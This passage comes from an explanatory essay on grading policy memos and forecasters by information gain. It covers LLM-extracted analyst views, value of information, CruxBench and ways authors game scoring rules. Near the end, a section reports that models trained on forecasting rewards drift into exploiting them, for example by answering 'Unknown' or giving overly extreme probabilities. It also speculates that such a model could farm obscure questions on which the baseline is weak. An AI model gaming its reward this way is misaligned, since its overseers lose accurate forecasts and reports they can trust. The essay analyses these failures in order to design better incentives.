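Authors rarely write about the same things, so a fixed list of questions leaves gaps. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, had a language model answer ten questions about each of 41,640 reports that one brokerage had published on US companies since 2017. The questions include whether the analyst expects revenue to grow, whether the shares look cheap and whether regulation will become more favourable. The model answered each question on a scale from −3 to +3 and gave a supporting quotation or paraphrase.

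A topic was scored zero only if the analyst expressed a neutral view on it, and was left blank if the report didn't discuss it. About 65% of the reports had no answer on shareholder returns (dividends and share buybacks), but only 3% had none on catalysts (coming events that could move the share price). A ranking of analysts would therefore draw on nearly all the reports for catalysts, but only about a third for shareholder returns.

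Kim and Lim tested whether the answers helped predict the brokerage's next change to its target price, its estimate of what the shares should cost. Their measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. The "no text" forecast uses only the company's sector and the latest change.

| Information used | Next change is a raise | Next change is a cut |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.621 | 0.579 |
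| Answers to the ten questions | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| A numerical summary of the whole text | 0.658 | 0.630 |

The ten answers kept about half of what the whole text added for target price raises, and about two thirds for cuts. The rest gives some indication of how much a fixed list misses. These figures don't show whether the analysts were right about the companies, because a new target price is just the brokerage's later opinion.

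The questions also produced weaker predictions for banks and real estate than for other industries, and Kim and Lim suggest adding questions about credit quality and occupancy. A list designed for memos on factories would likewise work less well for memos on hospitals.

### How should silence be scored?

An adviser may leave out a topic because it seems obvious or irrelevant, because there was no space, or because they don't know the answer. The text usually doesn't show which. Suppose electricity prices rose (baseline 80%) and unemployment near the factories fell (baseline 70%), and the battery memo addressed neither. Its average gain on the four-question list then depends on how the grader treats the two omissions.

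| Treatment of silence | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Leave the question out | −0.11 bits |
| Use the baseline forecast | −0.05 bits |
| Treat silence as a forecast of 50% | −0.34 bits |

Leaving out questions the memo doesn't address favours authors who write only about what they know well. Using 50% credits the adviser with a forecast nobody made, and the penalty is largest for omitting the most obvious answers. Using the baseline is fairest for measuring information gain, since someone who reads nothing about electricity prices in the memo will keep their prior belief about them. The drawback of the baseline is that an empty memo scores zero, which is higher than this memo's score.

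Kim and Lim replaced blanks with zeros in their statistical models. Marking the blanks separately or carrying forward the last known answer gave about equally good predictions. This is reassuring for predicting target prices, but it is little help in deciding how to rank authors.

Some measures penalize omissions directly. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025), a language model has to write a text containing all the claims on a given list and no others. Its score combines precision, the share of the text's claims that have support, with recall, the share of the list that the text covers. A text that covers two of ten claims and makes no mistakes has 100% precision and 20% recall, and the harmonic mean, the usual way to combine the two, is only 33%. Calculating recall requires a list because usually nobody can write down everything that an ideal text would contain.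 A fixed list of questions allows the same calculation for memos, although it would penalize an adviser for leaving out topics unrelated to the subsidy.

The number of questions a forecaster answers may also be evidence of skill. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, studied forecasters who could choose which questions to answer. Good forecasters answered more questions than bad ones, and including this in a statistical model could improve its estimates of ability. But those forecasters had seen the questions and chose to skip some. The adviser never saw the list, so it is safer to report the number of questions answered next to the score than to adjust the score.

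### The value of information

Choosing predictions by relevance requires measuring relevance, which starts with expressing the main conclusion as a target question. Suppose the adviser wants to keep the subsidy because it will create an industry that can supply the country. The target question could be whether domestic factories will supply at least half of the country's grid batteries in 2035.

The value of information is how much learning the answer to another question is expected to reduce uncertainty about the target. For a probability *p*, uncertainty in bits is

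H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, and zero when the answer is certain. If *c* is the probability that the answer to the other question is yes, and the target's probability would become *p₁* after a yes and *p₀* after a no, then

value of information = H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)

Suppose that the target has a probability of 30%. There is a 40% chance that factories will add at least 10 gigawatt-hours by the end of 2029. The target's probability would rise to 60% if they do and fall to 10% if they don't. The value of information is

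0.881 − 0.4 × 0.971 − 0.6 × 0.469 = 0.21 bits

The answer would therefore be expected to remove about a quarter of the uncertainty about 2035. The same calculation for all five predictions, with invented estimates, gives this ranking:

| Question | Chance of yes | Target after yes | Target after no | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 gigawatt-hours added? | 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.21 bits |
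| Subsidy upheld in court? | 50% | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Neighbour's subsidy extended? | 85% | 27% | 47% | 0.016 bits |
| Demand growing? | 97% | 31% | 2% | 0.012 bits |
| Lithium cheaper? | 60% | 31% | 28.5% | 0.0005 bits |

A fall in demand would be a disaster for the industry, but it is so unlikely that asking about it has little value. Safe predictions therefore rank low automatically. The price of lithium is uncertain but hardly matters, because foreign competitors pay the same price. The adviser's worst forecast was about lithium, which is why the memo scores so well when only relevant predictions count.

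The value of information ranks questions regardless of how well anyone answered them, so the top two would still have been the right ones to grade if the adviser had been wrong about both. Someone other than the author should make the estimates before the outcomes are known. Otherwise a grader friendly to the author could decide afterwards that lithium never mattered.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a way to find such questions by interviewing experts. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction. They then named an event that was at least 10% likely by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly change their estimate if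 it happened. They repeated this for later dates. The resulting chain of events and updated probabilities is a conditional tree. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with settlement criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and 13 questions went on to a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question. For every question, participants estimated the event's probability and the probability of extinction if it happened. These estimates are enough to calculate the value of information, since the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen follows by arithmetic. McCaslin and colleagues divided the result by H(p), the most that anyone could learn about the target, because people who already consider extinction very unlikely have little uncertainty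 to remove.

The superforecasters also rated some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. Among questions due later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The most informative question, about AI causing more than a million deaths and the world failing to respond effectively, would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the most informative popular question.

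These averages come from very few people. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cut off many people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. It averaged 3.55%, but one of the eight superforecasters rated it at 25%, so the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The quick first round also filtered questions poorly. A question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half as a check, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

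A prediction's relevance depends on what people already believe. For the experts, who put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, the most informative question was whether there would still be no safely aligned human-level AI by 2070. The answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty, but only 0.4% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The superforecasters' average risk estimate was 0.25%. Supporters and opponents of the battery subsidy might likewise disagree about which predictions matter, so a grader should collect estimates from both sides.

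People may even disagree about whether an event should raise or lower an estimate. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked why experts thought a warning event would make extinction more likely, when it could also prompt governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of its projects, a largely overlapping group had said warning events with many deaths would lower their estimate.

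Informative questions can also overlap. If a court strikes down the battery subsidy, new factories become less likely, so the 0.21 and 0.15 bits can't simply be added. To deal with this, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of answers to four questions. The forecasters' average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high if all four warning events happened, and 0.3 times as high if none did. But the number of combinations doubles with every question, which limits how many questions this method can cover.

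The process took more than 20 interviews, which would be far too much work for an ordinary memo. The researchers suggest holding shorter interviews, with one or two questions each, and using language models for part of the work.

### Can language models find the questions that matter?

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find valuable questions without interviews. It used 293 already settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket as targets. For each target, eight models received up to ten news articles from before a chosen date. Each model then proposed one "crux", a question that should be settled within 30 days of that date and whose answer should change people's estimate of the target.

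Another model settled the cruxes and recorded when the answers became known. The researchers then compared the target's average market price in the 24 hours before and after that moment. If the price moved from *p* to *p′*, the crux scored D(p′, p), the same measure of distance between two probabilities as in the formula for expected information gain. Averaged over both possible answers, this distance equals the value of information. In the example with new factories,

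0.4 × D(0.6, 0.3) + 0.6 × D(0.1, 0.3) = 0.4 × 0.277 + 0.6 × 0.168 = 0.21 bits

Only one of a crux's two possible answers occurs, so the score of a single crux isn't its value of information. But the average score over many cruxes estimates how good a model is at finding them.

The average reduction in uncertainty after the event would be the same, but Dai and colleagues preferred the distance because informative news can make people less certain. In their example, a scandal lowers a candidate's chances from 90% to 50%. Uncertainty rises by 0.53 bits, so a score based on the reduction in uncertainty would be negative, whereas the distance is 0.74 bits.

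Cruxes that could not be settled scored zero, so a model gained nothing by being vague. Between 86% and 95% of each model's cruxes could be settled. One exception was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *Time* in a given period, because confirming a "no" would have required checking every issue.

| Source of the crux | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits |
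| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits |
| The other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 bits |
| A random moment in the period | 0.007 bits |
| The largest price movement in the period, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits |

The scores correlated at 0.90 with a general index of the models' abilities. But even the best models did only slightly better than random timing, and the other five were not significantly better than random. The researchers also made eight comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Newer models may do better, but they can't be tested on past questions if they might already know the outcomes.

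The cruxes did have some practical use. When other models were given the answers to Claude's cruxes, the Brier score of their forecasts on the target questions improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Bosse and colleagues found a smaller benefit from breaking a question down into smaller ones without revealing any answers. Their AI forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

### Why market movement is an imperfect measure

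A price can move for reasons unrelated to the crux. One target question was whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans, which was in a legal dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. The price jumped on 12 November, when the group's return was announced. A crux about formal talks on restarting the group's activities scored 0.50 bits, and so did a crux about whether the members would make any public statement about their plans. This happened because the same news settled both, although a public statement could just as well have been an announcement that the group was breaking up.

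Prices also move before an answer is official. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one model's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When the police announced two arrests, the market probability that some of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year rose from about 24% to 43%, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already expected them, and the second crux scored 0.002 bits. The two cruxes would have been almost equally useful to anyone who wanted to know about the jewels.

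If an event never happens, the market may not react at any single moment. About 64% of the cruxes were settled as "no" because the deadline passed. Traders had probably been lowering their expectations for weeks, so the price hardly moved on the last day. The method therefore favours questions about sudden announcements. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring cruxes were about such announcements, and its cruxes helped other forecasters less than those of the two models ahead of it.

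The largest obstacle to grading memos is that few of their conclusions have a prediction market. Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 Polymarket questions and had 293 left after excluding unsuitable topics, short or thinly traded markets, and all but one question per event. The one-per-event limit removed about half of the questions remaining at that point. Nobody is likely to trade on where a country will get its grid batteries in 2035. Without a market, a grader would have to ask forecasters or language models for the conditional probabilities, as McCaslin and colleagues did, and accept that these are opinions.

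### What extraction misses

All four policies leave out statements that don't imply a dated event, such as the quarter of judgments in the Canadian intelligence reports that explained past or current events. A memo's explanation of why earlier factories failed may be its most useful part, even if no prediction follows from it.

Some memos are useful because they mention something readers had overlooked. The adviser might point out that the grid operator has no rules for connecting large batteries, without predicting when it will write them. Other memos offer a different way of seeing the decision. If the adviser describes the subsidy as insurance against a blockade, the minister may accept that the factories will never be profitable and ask instead how quickly they could expand in an emergency. A grader who uses the 2035 market share as the target question would miss this change in the minister's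 thinking.

The LessWrong post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes a similar point about lists of conditional questions that all lead to one target. These lists show which events matter to whom, but people often disagree because they see the world differently. If two advisers divide the problem into different parts, they can't fully express their disagreement as different answers to the same questions.

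Reader improvement captures some of this, but someone still has to choose the questions, and a person who hasn't read the memo may not think of the ones its framing suggests. A grader could therefore ask readers to propose cruxes before and after reading, then have forecasters estimate each crux's value of information without knowing when it was proposed. If the later cruxes have higher value, the memo has helped readers see what to look for. A single memo's effect would probably be hard to detect, since even the best model in CruxBench beat random timing by only 0.009 bits.

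## How can authors be kept from committing only to safe predictions?

A grader can count only the predictions an author has made. A proper scoring rule makes it best for an adviser to answer honestly when asked about new factory capacity, but it gives the adviser no reason to raise the subject. The adviser could honestly write a memo predicting only that demand for batteries will grow.

### What each scoring rule rewards

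Suppose the adviser knows how the ministry will score the memo and believes the five probabilities from the example in the last section. An honest forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). Its expected information gain is D(p, b), which measures how far *p* is from the baseline *b*.

| Prediction | Adviser's belief | Baseline | Expected Brier score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
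| Demand grows | 97% | 97% | 0.03 | 0 bits |
| Neighbour extends its subsidy | 90% | 85% | 0.09 | 0.02 bits |
| Lithium gets cheaper | 80% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.13 bits |
| Court upholds the subsidy | 75% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 bits |
| At least 10 gigawatt-hours added | 69% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.25 bits |

With these numbers, the forecasts with the best Brier scores are the least informative. The adviser would publish different predictions under each scoring rule.

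| Scoring rule | What the adviser publishes | Expected score | Expected score for publishing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | Only growing demand | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Average information gain | Only new capacity | 0.25 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Total information gain | All four disagreements with the baseline | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |

Scoring an adviser by average Brier score encourages predictions that are nearly certain. Average information gain encourages the adviser to publish only the claim on which they disagree most with the baseline, because any other claim would lower the average. Of these measures, only total information gain gives the adviser a reason to publish every disagreement, and safe predictions do not change it.

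The model assumes that the adviser minds losing a bit exactly as much as they enjoy gaining one. If public failures make losses count twice as much as gains, the forecast of new capacity is worth 0.54 − 2 × 0.295 = −0.05 to the adviser. The other three disagreements also have negative value, so the adviser publishes none of the four. A ministry that wants informative memos should therefore judge advisers on many predictions together and avoid punishing single failures.

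### Ways to inflate the total

Rewarding total gain encourages authors to make more predictions. For example, an adviser can collect nearly the same gain three times by making separate forecasts for 10, 11 and 12 gigawatt-hours, unless the grader groups predictions that depend on the same event.

Vagueness is harder to deter. CruxBench could penalise claims that nobody can settle by giving them zero, because that was its lowest possible score. With information gain, scores can be negative, so zero is better than a loss. Suppose the adviser words the capacity forecast so that everyone would recognise a success but a failure would be arguable. If failures count as zero, the expected gain rises from 0.25 to 0.54 bits. Before the outcome is known, the grader should therefore decide whether each claim can be settled, and ask the author to reword or drop any that can't.

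Authors can also raise their score by deleting failed predictions. Suppose an author gives 70% to each of ten events whose true probability and baseline are both 50%, and five of them happen. The total score is −1.26 bits. If the author removes three of the failures, it becomes +0.95 bits. The grader can prevent this by keeping a dated copy of the predictions.

Another trick is to hide a rare but large loss behind many small gains. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of research on testing forecasters, describes money managers who do this with derivatives and look good for long periods by measures such as the Sharpe ratio. An author can do the same with nearly safe predictions. If an author gives 99.9% to events that happen 95% of the time, and the baseline is 95%, each success gains 0.07 bits and each failure loses 5.6. The average is −0.21 bits per prediction, but ten such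 predictions have a 60% chance of all coming true, which would make the author appear to know something.

### When only the winner gets a prize

Contests that rank forecasters and reward only those at the top cause the opposite problem, because they encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) explains that most real contests work this way instead of paying everyone by score, partly because one large prize is better publicity than many small payments. The paper notes that such misreporting also occurs in real competitions.

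Suppose an honest adviser's 69% forecast of new capacity comes true and gains 0.79 bits. Twenty other advisers know nothing, and each picks an unrelated event with a correct baseline of 5% and forecasts it at 95%. Each of the twenty has a 95% chance of losing 4.25 bits and a 5% chance of gaining 4.25. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them finishes far ahead of the honest adviser.

A contest can still award a single prize by lottery, with each forecaster's chance of winning proportional to the improvement in their Brier score. Forecasters then have the best chance of winning if they aim for the best expected score. But public reputation can also work like a winner-take-all prize if readers remember the one commentator who predicted a crash and forget the others who made equally wild guesses.

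### Passing a test without knowing anything

Some graders use no baseline and ask only whether an author's record is good enough to show that the author knows something. *Calibration and Expert Testing* (Olszewski, 2015) surveys results showing that someone who knows the test but nothing about the events can often pass it.

The easiest test to game compares the average forecast with the share of events that happened. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) derives a strategy that passes it: start with 0%, then always forecast whatever happened last time. If ten events turn out yes, no, no, yes, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, the forecasts are 0%, 100%, 0%, 0%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 100%, 0%. They average 50%, and 60% of the events happened. The gap is never more than one divided by the number of events, so it shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer. Yet seven of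 these ten forecasts were completely wrong, and the ten together have a Brier score of 0.70, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Calibration is a stricter test because the observed frequency must match each stated probability separately. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Their survey explains the proof as a game against Nature. If Nature announced its plan, including how it makes any random choices, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain, round it slightly and be almost perfectly calibrated. Since the forecaster has a good reply to every plan, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that one random strategy does about as well against all plans, even if Nature announces nothing.

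Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that graders should use the Brier score instead of calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards discrimination, which takes knowledge. They show that a grader can correct miscalibration as the forecasts arrive. If an adviser's earlier forecasts of 70% came true only 40% of the time, the grader reads the next 70% as 40%. In the long run, this correction lowers the Brier score by at least the amount of miscalibration. The correction doesn't stop authors from choosing easy questions.

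Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extended the result from calibration to a very broad class of tests. In their example, Alice tests Bob, who claims to know the probabilities behind a series of events. They make three assumptions:

- Alice's test nearly always passes someone who reports the true probabilities, whatever these are.
- The test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts Bob actually made.
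- Bob knows the test and may choose his forecasts at random.

Under these assumptions, Bob has a strategy that passes almost as reliably as a true expert's forecasts would, even if he knows nothing and Alice collects data forever.

If Bob must give Alice a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after every possible course of events, some tests can expose him. But Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* that he can still delay rejection for any number of periods he chooses in advance. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either. Foster and Vohra point out that Bob can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and a mixture of tests that pass true experts also passes true experts.

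However, Bob's strategy may be too hard to carry out. Foster and Vohra describe a simple test that he could pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably nobody can do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

### Do these theorems apply to memos?

Memo authors can become calibrated more easily than Bob because they choose their own subjects, whereas he must make a forecast in every period. They can make only safe predictions and don't need a clever random strategy.

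An ignorant author who publishes twenty forecasts on the same day can't use the strategies for calibration, because they use past outcomes to correct later forecasts. But the author could still pass any test that nearly always passes honest authors by answering 50% every time. If all twenty events depended on one coin toss, either a certain list of outcomes or its exact opposite would occur, and 50% would be the honest answer for each event. The test must therefore accept 50% answers for both lists. Since every possible list belongs to such a pair, the test can never reject an author who always says 50%.

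A practical grader can drop the first assumption. If the twenty events are independent and each has a 50% chance, at least nineteen will have the same outcome only about 4 times in 100,000. A grader who sees such a result can reasonably reject the author, at the risk of being unfair to someone whose events really did depend on one coin toss. The economist Colin Stewart shows that effective testing is generally possible if the tester has prior beliefs about how events come about and accepts a small chance, according to those beliefs, of failing a true expert.

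Another approach is to restrict the theories an expert may propose. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) considers processes that an expert can learn from data, as in ordinary statistics. Its test requires the expert to name a date by which they will know enough to give a sharp prediction of future frequencies. True experts pass the test, and ignorant ones can't manipulate it. Requiring a date and a number is a good rule for memos too, but the proof doesn't apply to one-off events such as a court ruling on a subsidy.

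### Why comparison helps

Comparing two authors removes much of the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test of their reputations can identify which one. The test needs only a fixed amount of data for any desired precision.

Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 90% or 10%. Bob always says 50%. That is the correct forecast for someone who can't see the coin, so a test that accepts correct forecasts can't reject him. If Eve sees the coin and reports 90% or 10%, her forecasts gain an average of 0.53 bits a day over his. After ten days her expected lead is 5.3 bits, and a lead of that size means her forecasts gave the observed weather about 40 times the probability that his did.

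Information gain makes the same comparison, with the baseline in Bob's place. A total of *k* bits means that the author gave the outcomes 2ᵏ times the probability that the baseline gave them. If the baseline is right, the average value of this ratio for one prediction is

b × (q / b) + (1 − b) × (1 − q) / (1 − b) = 1

whatever *q* the author chooses. The average remains 1 for a series of independent predictions, so the ratio can't reach 32 more than once in 32 attempts on average. An ignorant author therefore has at most a 3% chance of gaining five bits, however cleverly they choose their questions and probabilities. Among a hundred ignorant authors, about three might still manage it.

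This limit holds only if the predictions are independent. An author who gives 70% to ten versions of one claim with a baseline of 50% has an even chance of gaining 4.9 bits. Comparison may also fail if no author knows the truth. Foster and Vohra report a later proof by Olszewski and Sandroni that ignorant forecasters can then each pass a test meant to identify a forecaster who does know it.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose grouping each expert's forecasts by what the other experts predicted and checking calibration within each group. For memos, a grader could check whether an adviser's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time both when the baseline is 40% and when it is 80%. If only about 40% come true when the baseline is 40%, the adviser added nothing to the baseline in those cases. This check needs far more predictions than one memo contains, but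 a ministry could run it on several years of memos.

### Hunting for weak baselines

The limit on an ignorant author's gains also depends on the baseline being right. Authors who want a high score therefore have a reason to look for questions where the baseline is poor. Suppose the adviser has read the minutes of a small town's council and is 95% sure it will approve a battery depot. The baseline, a language model that can't find the minutes, gives 50%. The adviser's expected gain is 0.71 bits, more than from all five predictions in the memo combined, although the minister doesn't care about the depot.

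An adviser could even predict events they control, such as whether they will publish a second memo in March. Outsiders can only guess, so the adviser gains almost a full bit by giving a 99% chance and then publishing the memo.

A better baseline reduces these gains but can't remove them, since some facts aren't public. Removing them all would also be wrong, because private knowledge about an important question is what a minister wants from an adviser. The grader should therefore exclude events under the author's control and weight the remaining gains by how much each question matters to the main conclusion.

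### Taking the choice away from the author

The most direct remedy is to have someone else write the questions after the memo appears. Readers then infer how the memo would answer them, or forecast the outcomes with and without having read it. The adviser can't know which questions will come up and gets no credit for raising only safe subjects. But the question writers must finish before the outcomes are known and be independent of both the adviser and the subsidy's opponents. An adviser who expects such questions may also write a little about everything, which makes the memo longer and less useful.

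A random audit takes less work because it settles only a sample of the memo's predictions, but the adviser can hide risky claims among safe ones. If a memo contains the four disagreements with the baseline and 21 safe predictions, a sample of two has a 70% chance of missing all four disagreements. Multiplying the sample's average gain by the number of predictions in the memo corrects for this on average, because it estimates the memo's total gain, but the estimate from a single memo would still be very noisy.

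Peer scoring compares advisers with colleagues who answered the same questions, so they gain nothing from easy questions that everyone gets right. It also gives advisers a reason to choose questions their colleagues know little about. With only two or three colleagues, one person's bad forecast can make everyone else look good. Peer scoring works best when someone other than the advisers sets the questions and many people answer them.

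If the score is in bits, precision needs no separate bonus. Suppose the adviser divides the 69% for new capacity into 50% for 10 to 15 gigawatt-hours and 19% for more than 15, while the baseline gives each range 20%. The expected gain rises from 0.25 to 0.35 bits. An adviser who can't divide the probability between the two ranges more accurately than the baseline gains nothing by doing so. A bonus for exact numbers regardless of the outcome would reward advisers for inventing them.

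Forethought suggests adding "counter-metrics" to its proposed browser tool to track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It also imagines leaderboards that score trustworthiness together with novelty. However, it is hard to measure how interesting a claim is. A language-model judge would be a poor choice, since Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a text without adding information can raise such a judge's score.

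The distance D(q, b) between an author's probability and the baseline is a more objective measure of how novel a claim is. A calibrated author's actual gains match these distances on average, so authors who inflate the distances by exaggerating will tend to gain less than their distances predict. The battery memo's distances add up to 0.58 bits, and its actual gain was 0.45 bits. Five predictions are too few to interpret that difference, but a large shortfall over hundreds of predictions would show that the author regularly overstates their disagreements with the baseline.

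### When the author is a model trained on the score

A human adviser might never work out how to exploit a scoring rule. A model trained on the score can find a way without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever earned a high reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives an example of this. Its researchers trained a language model to answer open questions about news events, such as who would become prime minister, and to give a probability *q* that its answer was right. One version of the reward was

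- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer
- −q² for a wrong answer

This reward is a version of the Brier score, so the model does best by reporting its honest probability of being right. When an answer has a probability *p* of being right, reporting q = p gives an expected reward of p². For a guess with a 10% chance, that is 0.01, barely more than the zero earned by answering "Unknown" with a probability of zero. After training, about 40% of the model's answers were "Unknown", with a probability close to zero.

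The researchers then added one point for every right answer. The expected reward for the 10% guess rose to p + p² = 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on *q*, so the model still couldn't raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence. This version was more accurate than the one trained on the Brier score alone, with an equally good Brier score. Rewarding accuracy alone had made the model so overconfident that its Brier reward was below zero, worse than always answering "Unknown".

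The extra point worked because the researchers chose the questions. If authors chose their own, they would earn a point for every obvious prediction that came true.

A training method can also undo a proper scoring rule's incentive for honest predictions. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that the division, unlike the subtraction, can change which probability the model learns to report. With large groups, the target becomes each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of rewards when that outcome occurs, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%.

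Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's answers vary slightly around 80%. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The new target is therefore

(0.8 / 1) / (0.8 / 1 + 0.2 / 4) = 94%

As the model's answers move towards 94%, the imbalance grows and the target becomes even more extreme. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division, using the Brier score in one pair of runs and the log score in another. In both pairs, dividing made both scores worse but hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. It mainly hurt calibration, by making the probabilities too extreme.

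Rewarding information gain instead of the plain log score would not change what these models learn, because someone else sets their questions and the baseline's score on a question is the same whatever the model answers. The choice of reward would matter if a model could choose its questions. Ye and colleagues' best model had an average log score 0.40 below the crowd's, compared with 0.73 below before training. If it could see the crowd's forecasts, it would do better to copy them, which would bring its information gain to zero.

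A model with more freedom might instead write thousands of obscure questions on which the baseline is weak, with almost no effort. No model had that freedom in either experiment, so it is unknown how soon training would lead to this. Anyone who trains a model to write analyses should have the questions come from people or from a separate model that doesn't share the reward.

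## What can be done when the outcome lies years away?

According to the battery memo, the subsidy will create an industry able to supply the country. Nobody can know before 2036 whether domestic factories supplied half of the country's grid batteries in 2035. The minister will have made the decision long before then, and the adviser may have retired.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* rejects waiting for events as too slow a way to give a language model feedback during training. Distant outcomes also delay the evaluation of human forecasters. *The forecasting proficiency test*, a blog post by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. That project's participants needed nine months to build such a record. With ten-year questions, they would have needed at least ten years.

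Forecasts also become harder to settle as they age. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collects examples from the 1970s and 1980s. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000 takes more work because someone has to find the system's technical records. Open Philanthropy also warns that a government agency may stop measuring something reliably before the deadline. By 2035 the statistics office might count car batteries and grid batteries together.

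Delay also affects which analyses get graded. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, recovered 248 reports from a Dutch military archive but excluded 30 because their forecasts' deadlines had not passed. Among reports written at the same time, such a rule removes those with the longest-range forecasts.

### Replacing the outcome with a probability

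Several of the substitutes for waiting have the same basic form. They replace the unknown outcome with a later estimate of its probability, *r*. If *q* is the memo's probability and *b* the baseline forecast, the memo's interim gain is

r log₂(q / b) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − b))

Suppose the memo implies a 55% chance that domestic factories will supply half of the grid batteries in 2035, and the baseline is 30%. The memo will gain 0.87 bits if they do and lose 0.64 bits if they don't. If informed forecasters in 2030 put the chance at 60%, the memo's interim gain is 0.6 × 0.87 − 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.27 bits. If they put it at 10%, the memo has an interim loss of 0.49 bits.

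The interim gain is an average of the two possible final gains, weighted by how likely each outcome now looks. If the later forecasts are well calibrated regardless of what the memo said, the interim gain equals the final gain on average. A ministry could then grade its advisers in 2030 without systematically favouring anyone.

But the forecasters must not base their estimate on the memo, or the adviser will get credit for being persuasive. If nothing relevant has happened by 2030 and they still say 30%, the interim gain is −0.18 bits. If the memo has persuaded them to say 45%, the gain is +0.04 bits.

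### Proxy outcomes

One source for *r* is a proxy outcome, an earlier observation used in place of a distant one. In the earlier example, the chance of supplying half the grid batteries in 2035 rises to 60% if factories add at least 10 gigawatt-hours by the end of 2029 and falls to 10% if they don't. Conditional trees are one way to find such early events, but their probabilities are opinions, and economists prefer to use data to estimate the link between the early event and the later outcome.

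Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to do this for the effects of a policy. Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes help more pupils to finish school. It has an experiment with smaller classes, but so far only the pupils' test scores. It also has older records of other pupils, with both their scores and whether they graduated. The method has three steps:

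1. Use the older records to learn how scores predict graduation.
2. Use that relationship to predict graduation for every pupil in the experiment. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction for pupils in small classes with the average for the others.

Suppose small classes raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 3. If each maths point goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each reading point with a rise of 1, the estimated effect on graduation is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

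Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, a randomized trial had shown that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The team set aside the later Riverside data and tried to estimate this effect from the first few quarters. They learned the link between early and later employment, earnings and welfare payments from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

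| Quarters of Riverside data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

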